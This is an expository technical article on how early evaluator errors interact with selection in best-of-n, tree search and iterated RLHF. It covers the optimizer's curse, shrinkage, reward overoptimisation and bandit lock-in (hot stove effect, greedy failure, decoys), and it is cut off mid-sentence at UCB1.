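# Early Evaluator Optimism and Lock-In in Search and Iterated Training

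## Evaluators, early estimates and what lock-in means

Many machine learning methods generate several candidates, use an evaluator to score each one, and focus further effort on those with the highest scores. The evaluator can be almost anything that produces a score, such as a neural network that predicts human approval, a program that checks a proof, a majority vote among sampled answers, or a result on held-out validation data.

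An evaluator's mistaken estimates usually improve as data accumulate, but in search and iterated training the estimates also determine which data the system collects. An option scored too high gets more trials, which can expose the error, while an option scored too low may get no more trials. Optimism here means an estimate above an option's true value. Lock-in means that early estimates have a lasting effect on the outcome, no matter how much correct evidence the process could have used later.

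### Best-of-n, tree search and training loops

In best-of-n, the simplest case, a language model samples n answers to a question, the evaluator scores them all, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of language model training, points out that this procedure leaves the model unchanged. The winner's score tends to be too high even if each score is right on average, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse, but the process ends after one round of scoring.

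Tree search builds an answer in steps and uses the evaluator many times. Each node of the tree is a partial solution, and its children are possible continuations. *ReST-RL* (2025), a method for improving language models' reasoning, contains a typical version. Starting from the question, the algorithm moves down the tree, each time to the child S′ of the current node S with the largest value of

v(S′) + c · √((ln N(S) + 1) / (N(S′) + ε)).

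Here v(S′) is the child's average score so far, N counts visits, c sets how strongly the search favours rarely visited children, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When the algorithm reaches a node without children, it samples continuations, scores them, and adds the results to the averages of the nodes above. The search therefore visits a child with a high early score more often, and the new scores dilute the early one. It does not return to a child with a low early score until that child's exploration bonus, the square-root term, has grown enough for the child to be selected.

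The third setting is a training loop, in which the model repeatedly generates answers, an evaluator scores them, and developers use the scores to update the model. Each update changes the policy, the probabilities with which the model chooses its answers. In rejection sampling, as Lambert describes it, the model writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, the evaluator ranks them, and developers fine-tune the model on the top ones. Reinforcement learning does something similar in smaller steps, raising the probability of answers that score well and lowering the probability of the others.

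The best-known such loop is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to raise the reward model's score. Developers usually subtract from this score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting one. The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of their new probability to their old one. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. By 2026, according to Lambert, leading models go through many rounds of training. In iterative RLHF, developers also retrain the reward model on answers from the current policy. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes how the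 policy then generates the reward model's training data while the reward model steers the policy.

Search and iterated training affect each other. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes how developers turn solutions found by search into training data. Through this training, a mistaken score that would otherwise affect only one answer can influence the model's weights.

### Why the first estimates are the worst

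An estimate of an option x has three parts:

estimate(x) = true value(x) + bias(x) + noise(x).

Noise averages out over repeated independent trials, and the standard deviation of the average falls as one over the square root of the number of trials. Bias is the error that remains no matter how many trials are averaged.

Suppose a model has two strategies for a class of problems, and a strategy's value is the share of those problems it would solve. Strategy A's true value is 0.60 and strategy B's is 0.70. The evaluator first scores A at 0.75 and B at 0.65. It overrates A by 0.15 and underrates B by 0.05, an error of 0.20 in the comparison, which is twice B's true lead. Only this relative error affects the choice. If the evaluator had overrated both strategies by 0.15, B would still have scored higher.

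Chance could produce scores like these, for example if A succeeded in 15 of 20 trials and B in 13 of 20. At that sample size, the standard deviation of the difference is √((0.24 + 0.21)/20), or 0.15, and chance error would favour A by 0.20 or more in roughly one case in eleven. With 100 trials each, the standard deviation is 0.067, and an error that large would be rare. So one reason to distrust early estimates is that they rest on few samples.

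Another reason is that the evaluator may have had no training on what it now scores. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) analysed this problem for RLHF in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The reward model learns from pairs of answers that the starting model wrote. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score answers unlike those it learned from. If it cannot represent human preferences exactly, the parameters that best fit the old answers are generally not the ones that best fit the new answers. Even unlimited comparisons of old answers would not remove this error, so it is bias in the terms above.

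A reward model is probably most accurate at the start of training, when the answers are of a familiar kind, and it gets less accurate as the policy moves away from them. "Early" here therefore refers to the evaluator's first contact with a new kind of answer, which may come late in a run.

Whether an evaluator's error acts as bias or noise also depends on what the process resamples. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) trained a verifier for school mathematics problems and compared its scores for ten correct solutions to each problem. The scores differed widely, especially on hard problems, and the paper warns that such scores can trap a search in one locally good branch. If a verifier always gives the same text the same score, rescoring a solution repeats the same error. Some of the error would average out across many solutions that use the same strategy.

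Evaluators do not always become more optimistic as training changes the model they score. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a language model judge that scored a small model's answers during 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers compared its rewards with an answer key on all 25,600 answers in each run, and the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout. This evidence comes from short runs on questions with checkable answers.

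### A test for lock-in

Path dependence is any influence of early events on later ones. Nearly every learning process has some, but lock-in is much narrower. In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) distinguishes two kinds of path dependence for the social sciences. A process is outcome-dependent if what happens in one period depends on earlier periods, and equilibrium-dependent if the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on earlier periods. Page illustrates the difference with early Stuart England, where men took turns holding elected office. Who held a seat in a given year depended on who had held it before, but over time each eligible man held it about equally often.

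Applied to evaluators, this gives a test:

1. Run the same pipeline twice, with the same starting model, data and settings, and change only the early scores.
2. After a fixed point, give both runs a correct evaluator, one that returns the true value of anything the process submits to it.
3. Keep going, and track the difference in outcome, averaged over many random seeds because individual runs differ anyway.

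If the difference shrinks towards zero as the runs get longer, the early scores caused path dependence but no lock-in. If it levels off above zero, they caused lock-in. In the example, one run would start from scores of 0.75 and 0.65, and the other from the true scores of 0.60 and 0.70.

The correct evaluator scores only what the process submits. In the run that began with the wrong scores, the process could get an accurate score for B at any step, but only by trying B. The definition therefore refers to evidence that the process could have used.

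Page discusses a standard theorem that gives conditions under which lock-in cannot happen. If a process has a finite number of states, the rule for moving between them never changes, and it can get from any state to any other, then it has a single long-run distribution that early events don't affect. Real training can break these conditions. For instance, a shrinking learning rate changes the rule over time. A neglected strategy does remain reachable in principle, because a standard language model gives every possible answer a probability above zero, as Ackermann and colleagues note. But it may not appear in any feasible number of samples.

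Few published experiments carry out the full test. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) comes close, but it varied a training setting rather than the scores. It used DPO, which trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with a parameter β that controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point. One group of models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. Another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then for 200 at 0.01. Both ended on the same setting, but the first group averaged +0.29 on a measure of logic and the second averaged −0.12. The first group scored higher in all five seeds. A paired t-test gave p = 0.032, and a rank-based test gave p = 0.0625, the lowest value it can return with five pairs.

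The result is suggestive, but the second group also had twice as much training, which could also explain the gap. The comparison covers only 200 steps at the shared setting, and the gap might have closed after 2,000.

### Slow correction, partial influence and capture

Early errors can persist to three different degrees, and Page's models of coloured balls in an urn give a clean picture of each.

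Slow correction means that the difference fades, but only after the budget has run out. In Page's Balancing Process, someone draws a maroon or brown ball at random and returns it with an extra ball of the opposite colour. An early run of maroon makes brown more likely, and the shares move back towards one half. Slow correction is not strictly lock-in, because more computation would fix it. But that is little help to a developer who needs 20,000 steps and can run only 200. Page likewise warns that an equilibrium can be too far off to be a useful prediction. Anyone who claims that an error "washes out" should therefore state how many steps that takes.

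With permanent partial influence, the process settles down, but early events affect where it settles. In the Pólya Process, the extra ball has the same colour as the one drawn, and the share of maroon balls converges to 80% in one history and perhaps 63% in another. In the running example, a model would keep using A indefinitely for 30% of problems in one run and 10% in the twin run.

Under complete capture, only one option remains. Page's Locked-out Process starts with ten balls of each colour and removes one at random in each of the first 19 periods. After that, every draw returns the one ball left.

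Errors can become permanent even while correct evidence keeps arriving. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI adviser and N − 1 people who all estimate the same quantity. Each person keeps receiving unbiased measurements, but also treats the adviser's view as independent evidence, even though the adviser formed it partly from that person's own view. The outcome depends on the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where λ₁ is the adviser's trust in each person and λ₂ is each person's trust in the adviser. The estimates converge on the truth with probability one if the product is below 1, and with probability zero if it is above 1, because the loop then recounts old measurements faster than new ones come in. All 15 simulated runs with the product at 1.1 settled on a false value.

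Partial influence may be less common in neural networks than in urn models. The Alignment Forum post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* considers a network that could settle into either of two stable solutions. The effect of a small push towards the other solution would fade almost completely, while a large enough push would move the network to that solution, where it would stay. The post presents this as a hypothesis to test experimentally.

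### Cases that resemble lock-in

A reward model that overrates long answers by the same amount throughout training has a persistent bias. Runs with quite different early scores would all end in long answers, so the early estimates play no special part in the outcome. Persistent bias can do as much damage as lock-in, but when it occurs alone, correcting the reward model is enough to fix it. Fixing lock-in also requires making the process try the neglected option again or going back to an earlier version of the model.

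If A and B were both worth 0.70, early scores might permanently determine which one the model uses without making the result any worse. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, call this first-degree path dependence. In the second degree, the choice proves regrettable, but nobody could have known at the time. In the third, a better and feasible alternative was known, so the error was avoidable. They argue that writers on technology standards often prove the harmless kind and then claim the harmful one. The same mistake is easy to make with neural networks. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that altering a network by as little as 0.01% of its weights early in training leads to a clearly different network at the end, and that later alterations matter less. The two networks lie in separate regions of the space of possible weights, but that does not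 make either of them worse. For most purposes, the test should compare true value, which is the same whichever of two equally good options the model uses.

Overoptimisation is harder to distinguish from lock-in. During a run, the evaluator's score keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls, and the run does not recover by itself. But the evaluator is still wrong, so the run doesn't show whether the policy could recover under a correct one. Overoptimisation can also happen without any history. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that best-of-n with an imperfect reward model can give worse answers as n grows, although best-of-n has no memory and makes no updates. The question of lock-in arises only once a correct evaluator replaces the wrong one and training continues.

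Finally, a model may lose diversity without losing quality. For example, it may go from solving a problem in five ways to solving it in one, with the same accuracy. Qiu and colleagues use falling diversity as an observable measure of lock-in, which makes sense for their subject, the range of beliefs in a population. For a model with a measurable true value, it is better to treat lost diversity as a risk factor. The early scores have not reduced accuracy so far, but if B is among the abandoned methods, the correct evaluator will have only A's answers to score when it is introduced.

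## Why a selected option's score is too high

The optimizer's curse arises because an option is more likely to be selected when the error in its score is positive. Smith and Winkler named the effect in a 2006 paper on business decisions. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their main examples and gives a short proof.

Let μ be an option's true value and V its estimate, and suppose each estimate is unbiased. Call the option with the highest estimate w, for winner, and the truly best option b. Then

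V(w) − μ(w) ≥ V(w) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The first step holds because no option is truly better than b, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than w. The choice of b does not depend on the estimates, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the winner's excess, therefore averages at least zero. The errors don't have to be normal or independent.

With independent normal errors, the excess averages 0.85 standard deviations of the error for three equally good options, 1.03 for four, and 1.54 for ten. The excess is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then selected more often on merit. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the excess is 0.54 and the best option is selected 73% of the time. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 for this case, but Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's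 Curse"*, traced that figure to a simulation error.

Selection does not magnify errors that all options share, because they don't help any one option win.

A winner's inflated score is also a separate problem from a bad choice. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of business experiments, links the two with an identity. In the running example, strategy A wins with a score of 0.75, which is 0.15 above its true value and 0.05 above B's true value. The difference between those two gaps, 0.10, is the regret, or the value lost by choosing A over B. Lowering A's score without changing the winner would improve the forecast but leave the regret unchanged. In the study's simulations, picking the highest raw average was the best way to limit regret, even where other methods gave better estimates of the winner's value.

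### How much of the winner's lead is real

Suppose the candidates' true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance t², and the evaluator adds independent normal noise with mean zero and variance s². The scores then have variance t² + s². Write e(n) for the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws, which is about 0.85 for n = 3, 1.54 for n = 10 and 2.51 for n = 100. The winning score averages

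m + e(n) · √(t² + s²).

Among candidates with a given score V, the average true value is

m + k(V − m), where k = t²/(t² + s²).

The factor k is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. Putting the average winning score into this formula gives the winner's average true value:

m + e(n) · t²/√(t² + s²).

Subtracting this from the winning score leaves the excess:

e(n) · s²/√(t² + s²).

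If t and s are both 1, the best of 100 candidates scores about 3.55 above the mean but is truly only about 1.77 above it, so half of its apparent lead is luck. The best of ten would truly be only 1.09 above the mean, so the larger sample yields a better option even though it inflates the score more. In this model, selection raises true value unless t is zero.

The same formula can correct the overestimate. Replacing each score V with m + k(V − m) moves it towards the mean, which statisticians call shrinkage. On average, the winner's shrunken score equals its true value. Every score moves by the same proportion, so the ranking and the winner stay the same.

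Smith and Winkler recommend a general version of this, in which one starts from a prior distribution over true values, updates it with the estimates, and ranks the options by the result. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions. Records of many earlier comparisons can help. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) uses a model that pools information across experiments but lets the amount of shrinkage differ for each.

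### When the highest score is the wrong choice

The reassuring result depends on equal noise, thin-tailed errors and an evaluator without systematic bias.

A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates unequal noise with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but their labels carry dice-roll noise of up to 19 coins in either direction and range from 36 to 60. Choosing the highest label therefore yields five fewer coins than choosing the box labeled 50. Because the nine labels vary about as much as the dice alone would make them vary, a careful chooser would shrink the 60 almost all the way to their average of 48.6 and take the box labeled 50 instead. According to a forum comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, Denrell and Liu showed in 2012 that the top estimate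 is predictably the wrong choice when reliability varies enough between options.

For answers that are either right or wrong, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a race between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, and the wrong answers have a lower mean but a larger standard deviation. The difference in means dominates at small n, so accuracy at first rises. At large n the difference in spread dominates, and accuracy falls towards zero. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

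n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation for correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w those for wrong ones. If correct answers lead by 1 on average, a gap of 0.5 between the standard deviations gives an n* of about 7, while a gap of 0.25 gives about 3,000. A developer who has only rough estimates of the spreads therefore has little idea how large n can safely be.

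Best-of-n can even do worse than choosing at random. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that if normally distributed noise in the scores is greatest at one true value, the winner's true value approaches that value as n grows, however low it is. They simulated six settings in which the noise was greatest for the worst options, and in four of them the winner's true quality had begun to fall by n = 512. In one of those four, the evaluator's rank accuracy, a measure of how well it orders options overall, was still 0.828.

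Heavy-tailed noise can undermine selection even when every option has the same noise distribution. The effect depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer. Under normal noise, an error of ten standard deviations is far rarer than one of nine, so an extreme score is good evidence of a high true value. If true values have an upper limit, the true value of the best-of-n pick approaches it as n grows. Under Laplace noise, whose tails fall off exponentially, each equal increase in error size reduces the probability by the same factor, and the benefit of a larger n levels off. Under heavier-tailed noise, such as Student's t, an error of 100 is nearly as likely as one of 99. An extreme score is therefore almost no evidence of a high true value, and the winner's average true value falls back to that of a random pick.

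The simulations by Gui and colleagues match this theory. With the heaviest-tailed noise they tried, Student's t with six or fewer degrees of freedom, quality had started to fall by n = 512 in every case. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for moderately heavy tails the winning score can grow only as a power of log n, so best-of-n avoids the most severe failures possible in RLHF with a KL penalty.

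Bias in a score is harder to remove than noise. The usual way to avoid overrating a lucky winner is to choose it with one half of the data and score it on the other half. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives constructed examples in which this fails. A model may predict accurately for past decisions but badly for the unusual decisions that an optimiser picks, and a second model trained on more data about past decisions can repeat the mistake.

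They also simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could beat random assignment. Using the standard method still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of the real problem had reported gains of 22% to 75% using similar methods. Those gains may be genuine, since one of the original teams later supported its claims with estimates that don't rely on such a model, but the original method could not have established them.

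### Best-of-n with real reward models

Reward models for language models can have all of these faults. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* bounds the shortfall of best-of-n by the sum of two terms. One term falls roughly as 1/n and reflects the chance that no good answer has appeared yet. The other grows as ε√n, where ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers. It grows because a larger sample contains more of the rare answers that the reward model may badly overrate.

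The paper proposes a pessimistic alternative to best-of-n, which takes the highest-scoring of n answers. The alternative picks at random among answers that score above a threshold, with probability proportional to how far above it they score. No single high score can then dominate, however large n is. The researchers tested both rules with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. With n = 8,192 and the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.61% relative to the model's ordinary answers, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.87%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.12% and the pessimistic rule by 12.44%. Many of the other differences in the paper were within the margin of error. The test also gave the pessimistic rule an advantage, because the researchers tuned its main parameter but kept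 n fixed.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply the pessimism to each answer separately. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. A large prediction error suggests an answer is unusual, so they subtract a multiple of that error from its score. They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

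| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward score alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward score minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty clearly helps, but the last row shows that ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best on two of the three benchmarks. The method may have succeeded on those two mostly because the reward model was poor, and a better reward model would be a harder test.

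Another remedy is to choose n carefully. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) present HedgeTune, an algorithm that uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the n at which true quality peaks. In one experiment, they treated a large reward model's scores as the true scores and trained much smaller reward models to imitate its preferences. They had 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When true quality rose and then fell as n increased, tuning n recovered the peak. When the small reward model disagreed with the large one throughout, it was best not to select at all. The method needs true scores for calibration, which developers often lack.

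HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as n grows, which seems too strong as stated. Gui and colleagues prove only that quality has no more turning points in n than it has when plotted against score rank. If an evaluator's top 10% of answers were good, except that those in the top 0.1% were bad and those in the top millionth were good again, quality would rise, fall and rise again as n grew. A single peak is still a reasonable assumption within a limited range of n.

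Overoptimisation often does not occur. Gui and colleagues had four reward models score 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks. When the reward models could read both question and answer, they found no statistically supported fall in quality. When the models could read only the answer, one model's best n dropped from 64 to 4 on MATH-500, and accuracy at n = 256 was six percentage points below the peak. Across 65 other combinations of task and reward model, failures were rare and all occurred in code generation. Those tests used only 32 answers per prompt, so they cannot rule out failures at n = 500. The large declines that Yu and colleagues report came from a small reward model.

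### When a selection acquires memory

Best-of-n has no memory, so a single choice cannot cause lock-in, however bad the winner is. Once a correct evaluator takes over, the next choice depends only on the new answers and their true values.

A selection has lasting effects only if later steps build on it. Developers may train the model on the winner, which makes similar answers more likely in the future. A tree search may extend a winning partial solution and abandon the others. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, uses the highest estimated value among the actions available in one state to update its estimates for earlier states. These steps are not necessarily harmful. Under equal normal noise, for example, winners are still better on average, so training on them should help.

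A process can also store the winner's original score as the record to beat. Suppose it tests 100 options that are all truly worth 0, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. The best score will be about 2.51. A challenger truly worth 1 would then need a noise value above 1.51 to beat the record, which happens about 7% of the time, or once in about 15 attempts on average. If the process rescored the incumbent alongside the challenger, the challenger would win about 76% of the time. If it averaged four new scores for each, the challenger would win about 92% of the time.

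Rescoring takes extra computation and also makes it easier for a worse challenger to replace the incumbent. If each gets one new score, a challenger whose true score is 1 lower than the incumbent's would win 24% of the time, whereas it would almost never beat the old record. Averaging four new scores for each reduces that to 8%.

Shrinking both scores by the same proportion would not solve the problem, because it would leave their order unchanged. If the challenger came from the same pool as the incumbent, the higher score would be the best guide without further testing. An old high score does the most harm when later candidates come from a better pool, as they should in an improving process.

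Making the evaluator accurate makes the incumbent even harder to replace if its old score of 2.51 stays on record. The challenger occasionally beats that score when scoring is noisy, but never when it accurately receives a 1 every time. If no available option is worth more than 2.51, the incumbent stays permanently, which is lock-in in the strict sense. Scoring the incumbent again would reveal its true value, but the rules of the process never require it.

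The same thing can happen to an AI agent that edits a program and keeps an edit only if it beats the best validation score so far. Suppose 100 versions all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the agent scores each on a different random set of 200 questions. The highest score will be about 78%. A new version with a true accuracy of 73% would beat that only about one time in twenty. Using the same 200 questions for every version would reduce the inflation, because some of the error would be common to all the scores. But rescoring a deterministic program on those questions would return the same score, so correcting an inflated best score requires new questions.

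Business experiments often avoid the problem by design. In the champion-challenger tests that Berman and colleagues describe, the current version of a product (the champion) is the control, so each new test also gives it a new score.

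## Which early errors later evidence corrects

A champion that gets a new score in every test can lose a lead it won by luck. The effect of early optimism therefore depends on what happens to a score after the first choice. The argument that early optimism leads to lock-in has four premises:

1. Early scores are often wrong.
2. The process chooses the option with the highest score.
3. It gets new evidence only about the option it chooses.
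4. That evidence never reverses the choice.

Premises 1 to 3 describe many real systems fairly well, but they do not imply premise 4. If an option's score is too high, truthful evidence about it will, on average, pull the score down. The option stays selected only if its score stops falling before it reaches the best rival's score.

### Three versions of the running example

As before, strategy A scores 0.75 but is worth 0.60, and strategy B scores 0.65 but is worth 0.70. Suppose each score is an average over 20 trials, and the process always uses the strategy with the higher average. The process also receives ground-truth feedback, which is evidence about an option's value that does not depend on the evaluator or the model being trained, such as feedback from an answer key.

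A now succeeds in about 60% of new trials, so after 40 of them its record has typically gone from 15 successes in 20 to 39 in 60, an average of 0.65. A little later, A's average drops below B's, the process switches to B, and B's average climbs towards 0.70. By the time of the switch, the early error has led to about four fewer correct answers, and it causes no further loss unless B then has a bad run.

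In the second version, B starts with a score of 0.55. A's average falls towards 0.60 and, barring an unusually bad run, stays above 0.55, so the process never tries B again and loses 0.10 per problem indefinitely. A's inflated score doesn't cause this, because the process would not have returned to B even if A had started at its true value of 0.60.

The third version goes back to starting scores of 0.75 and 0.65, but all new scores come from the evaluator that overrated A. A stays at 0.75, so the process stays with A. This is persistent bias rather than lock-in. A correct evaluator would fix it, but would make no difference in the second version.

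*The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) proves an exact form of this asymmetry for options with yes-or-no results. If each option were tried forever, its running average would have a lowest point. A process that always picks the option with the highest current average eventually settles on the one whose lowest point is highest. For example, if A's average never falls below 0.58, B gets no more trials once its own average is below 0.58.

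A's average converges on 0.60, so its lowest point cannot be above 0.60, however high it starts. The process can therefore abandon B permanently only if B's average falls to 0.60 or lower at some point. Overrating A can delay the switch to B, but the process must also underrate B to abandon it permanently.

### The hot stove effect

Jerker Denrell and James March described this asymmetry in 2001 and called it the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one. People who have a bad first experience with something tend to avoid it, so they don't find out whether that experience was unrepresentative.

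Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that a milder version of the effect remains when a bad experience leads to fewer trials rather than none. In one example, payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with an average that is too low. Ten more samples shrink a first average of +1 to about 0.17, whereas one more sample shrinks a first average of −1 only to about −0.67.

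This bias disappears as samples accumulate. A learner who keeps sampling a disappointing option, even occasionally, will therefore correct the error slowly, but one who stops may never correct it.

More careful statistics only partly correct early errors. Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, who start from a correct prior distribution and allow for sample size. Their beliefs are right on average. But if the payoffs and the prior are normal and good early results lead to more sampling, most learners end up with beliefs below the prior mean, while a minority end up further above it.

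Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove a related theorem for any number of options. Every option's average score is, in expectation, at or below its true value if the process meets two conditions. First, raising an option's average, other things being equal, never stops the process from choosing it. Second, when the process does not choose an option, that option's scores do not affect which of the others it chooses.

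Their simplest example has only three trials. The process tries A and B once each, then gives the third trial to whichever did better, or to A if they tie. If the true success rates are a and b, the expected errors are

A: −½ · a(1 − a) · b and B: −½ · b(1 − b) · (1 − a).

For rates of 0.60 and 0.70, A's average is too low by 0.084 and B's by 0.042. This is consistent with the optimizer's curse, because Nie and colleagues average each option's score over all runs, while the curse applies to whichever option leads in a given run. In this example, the leader's final score averages about 0.84, although neither strategy is worth more than 0.70.

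A downward bias can occur without lock-in. Nie and colleagues also simulated 500 rounds of choices among three options with true means of 2, 1.5 and 1. With a method based on confidence bounds, the bias in the best option's average soon approached zero. With greedy choice, which always takes the option with the highest average, the bias levelled off below zero. In some runs, greedy choice dropped the best option after unlucky early results and never returned to it.

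### How often greedy choice fails

Researchers study such choices as multi-armed bandits, in which each option is an "arm" with an unknown average reward. Total regret is the reward lost by not always choosing the best arm, and it grows in proportion to time if an algorithm settles on a worse one.

In the textbook failure, a greedy algorithm starts by trying each arm once. If the best arm fails and another succeeds, the algorithm never returns to the best arm, because the best arm's average is 0 and the other arm's average always stays above 0. For A and B, the probability of this is 0.60 × 0.30, or 18%.

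Greedy choice can fail even with more starting trials. With ten trials of each strategy, the chance that B fails every time is only about six in a million, but *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) shows that much milder bad luck is enough. Greedy choice fails if the better strategy's starting average is somewhat below the other strategy's true value and the other strategy's average then stays above that starting average.

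Let N₀ be the number of starting trials per arm and Δ the gap between the arms' true values. If Δ is smaller than roughly 1/√N₀, the probability that greedy choice never tries the better arm again is at least on the order of 1/√N₀. Quadrupling the starting trials only halves this lower bound. When Δ is larger, the bound falls exponentially in N₀Δ². For A and B, whose gap is 0.10, reliably identifying the better strategy takes several hundred starting trials of each.

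The 2023 paper also proves a theorem about Bayesian agents who choose one after another and see all previous results. Suppose their prior is correct and gives A an expected lead of 0.10 over B, and each agent picks the option with the higher expected value. Then the probability that nobody ever tries B is at least 0.10.

The proof uses the fact that the expected lead of A, updated after each result, stays at 0.10 on average. An agent first tries B only once this lead has fallen to zero or below. The lead can never exceed 1, so the average can stay at 0.10 only if the lead remains positive throughout in at least 10% of cases. B is worse in some of those cases, but expected regret still grows in proportion to time if the prior leaves enough probability that B is much better.

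*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies whether a group finds the better option when each person makes several decisions in a row, and so may explore for their own benefit, and the group shares its results. One motivating case is people who try several prompts on an AI system and share what worked. In the paper's two-option model, each trial has a small cost and each person makes a fixed number of decisions. Whatever that number is, the group gives up on the better option with positive probability.

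### Decoys

So far, trying A has provided no information about B. If it did, greedy choice might correct itself without ever trying B. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows when this happens.

The greedy algorithm starts with a set of possible value functions, one of which is true. Each function gives a value for every option. In each round, the algorithm finds the function that best fits the results so far and picks the option with the highest value under that function.

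Let f* be the true function and a* its best option. Another function f in the set, with best option a, is a decoy if

f(a) = f*(a) < f*(a*).

Suppose the set contains the true function, A = 0.60 and B = 0.70, and another function, A = 0.60 and B = 0.50. The second function is a decoy because it is right about the option it ranks highest but wrong about a better one. An algorithm that relies on it chooses A and gets results that average 0.60, as the function predicts, so further trials of A provide no evidence against it.

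A problem is self-identifiable if learning the exact value of any inferior option is enough to show that the option is inferior. Equivalently, the problem has no decoys. For example, suppose the algorithm knows that the values of A and B add up to 1.30. Once it has tried A enough times to learn that A is worth 0.60, it can infer that B is worth 0.70 and switch to B without having tried it again.

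For finite sets of functions, the theorem covers every case. If the problem is self-identifiable, the greedy algorithm's total regret grows at most logarithmically with time, whatever the initial data. If there is a decoy and the algorithm starts with one trial of each option, it has a positive probability of forever choosing the option that is best under the decoy. Slivkins and colleagues point out that this probability could be quite low, so the theorem identifies where lock-in is possible but doesn't establish how often it occurs.

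Decoys are common even in simple problems. Suppose a program has two switches. The first adds 0.6 to the program's value when up and subtracts 0.6 when down, and the second does the same with 0.2. The program is worth 0.8 with both switches up, which is the best setting, and 0.4 with only the first up.

Suppose a false theory has the first switch adding 0.2 when up and the second adding 0.2 when down. The best setting would then be the first switch up and the second down, and its value would also be 0.4. Someone who always uses that setting can't tell the false theory from the truth. Slivkins and colleagues use this construction to show that almost all linear bandit problems have decoys. They prove similar results for polynomial value functions and for functions that are only required to change gradually between similar options.

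Greedy choice does better when circumstances vary from one decision to the next, as when a doctor treats different patients. If value depends linearly on the circumstances and these are diverse enough, all the unknown parameters can be learned from the results of any fixed rule for choosing options. But diversity is not enough if value can depend on the circumstances in any gradual way, because almost all problems then have decoys again.

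### Optimism about untried options

Because underestimates are the errors that tend to last, it is safer to err on the high side about options with few trials. One way to do this is to add imaginary successes to every option's record. The score becomes

(S + α) / (N + β),

where S is the number of successes, N is the number of trials, and α and β are the imaginary successes and trials.

In the version of the running example where B started at 0.55, with 11 successes in 20 trials, adding five imaginary successful trials to each record raises B's score to 0.64 and A's to 0.80. Because A succeeds in 60% of new trials, its score falls to 0.64 after about 100 of them, and the process then returns to B. Without the imaginary successes, it would probably never have returned to B.

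A fixed number of imaginary successes makes lock-in less likely but doesn't rule it out, because B could have a worse run of luck. Zhou and colleagues show that the probability of settling on a worse option falls exponentially as this starting optimism increases.

Upper confidence bounds go further. A standard algorithm called UCB1 picks the option with the largest value of

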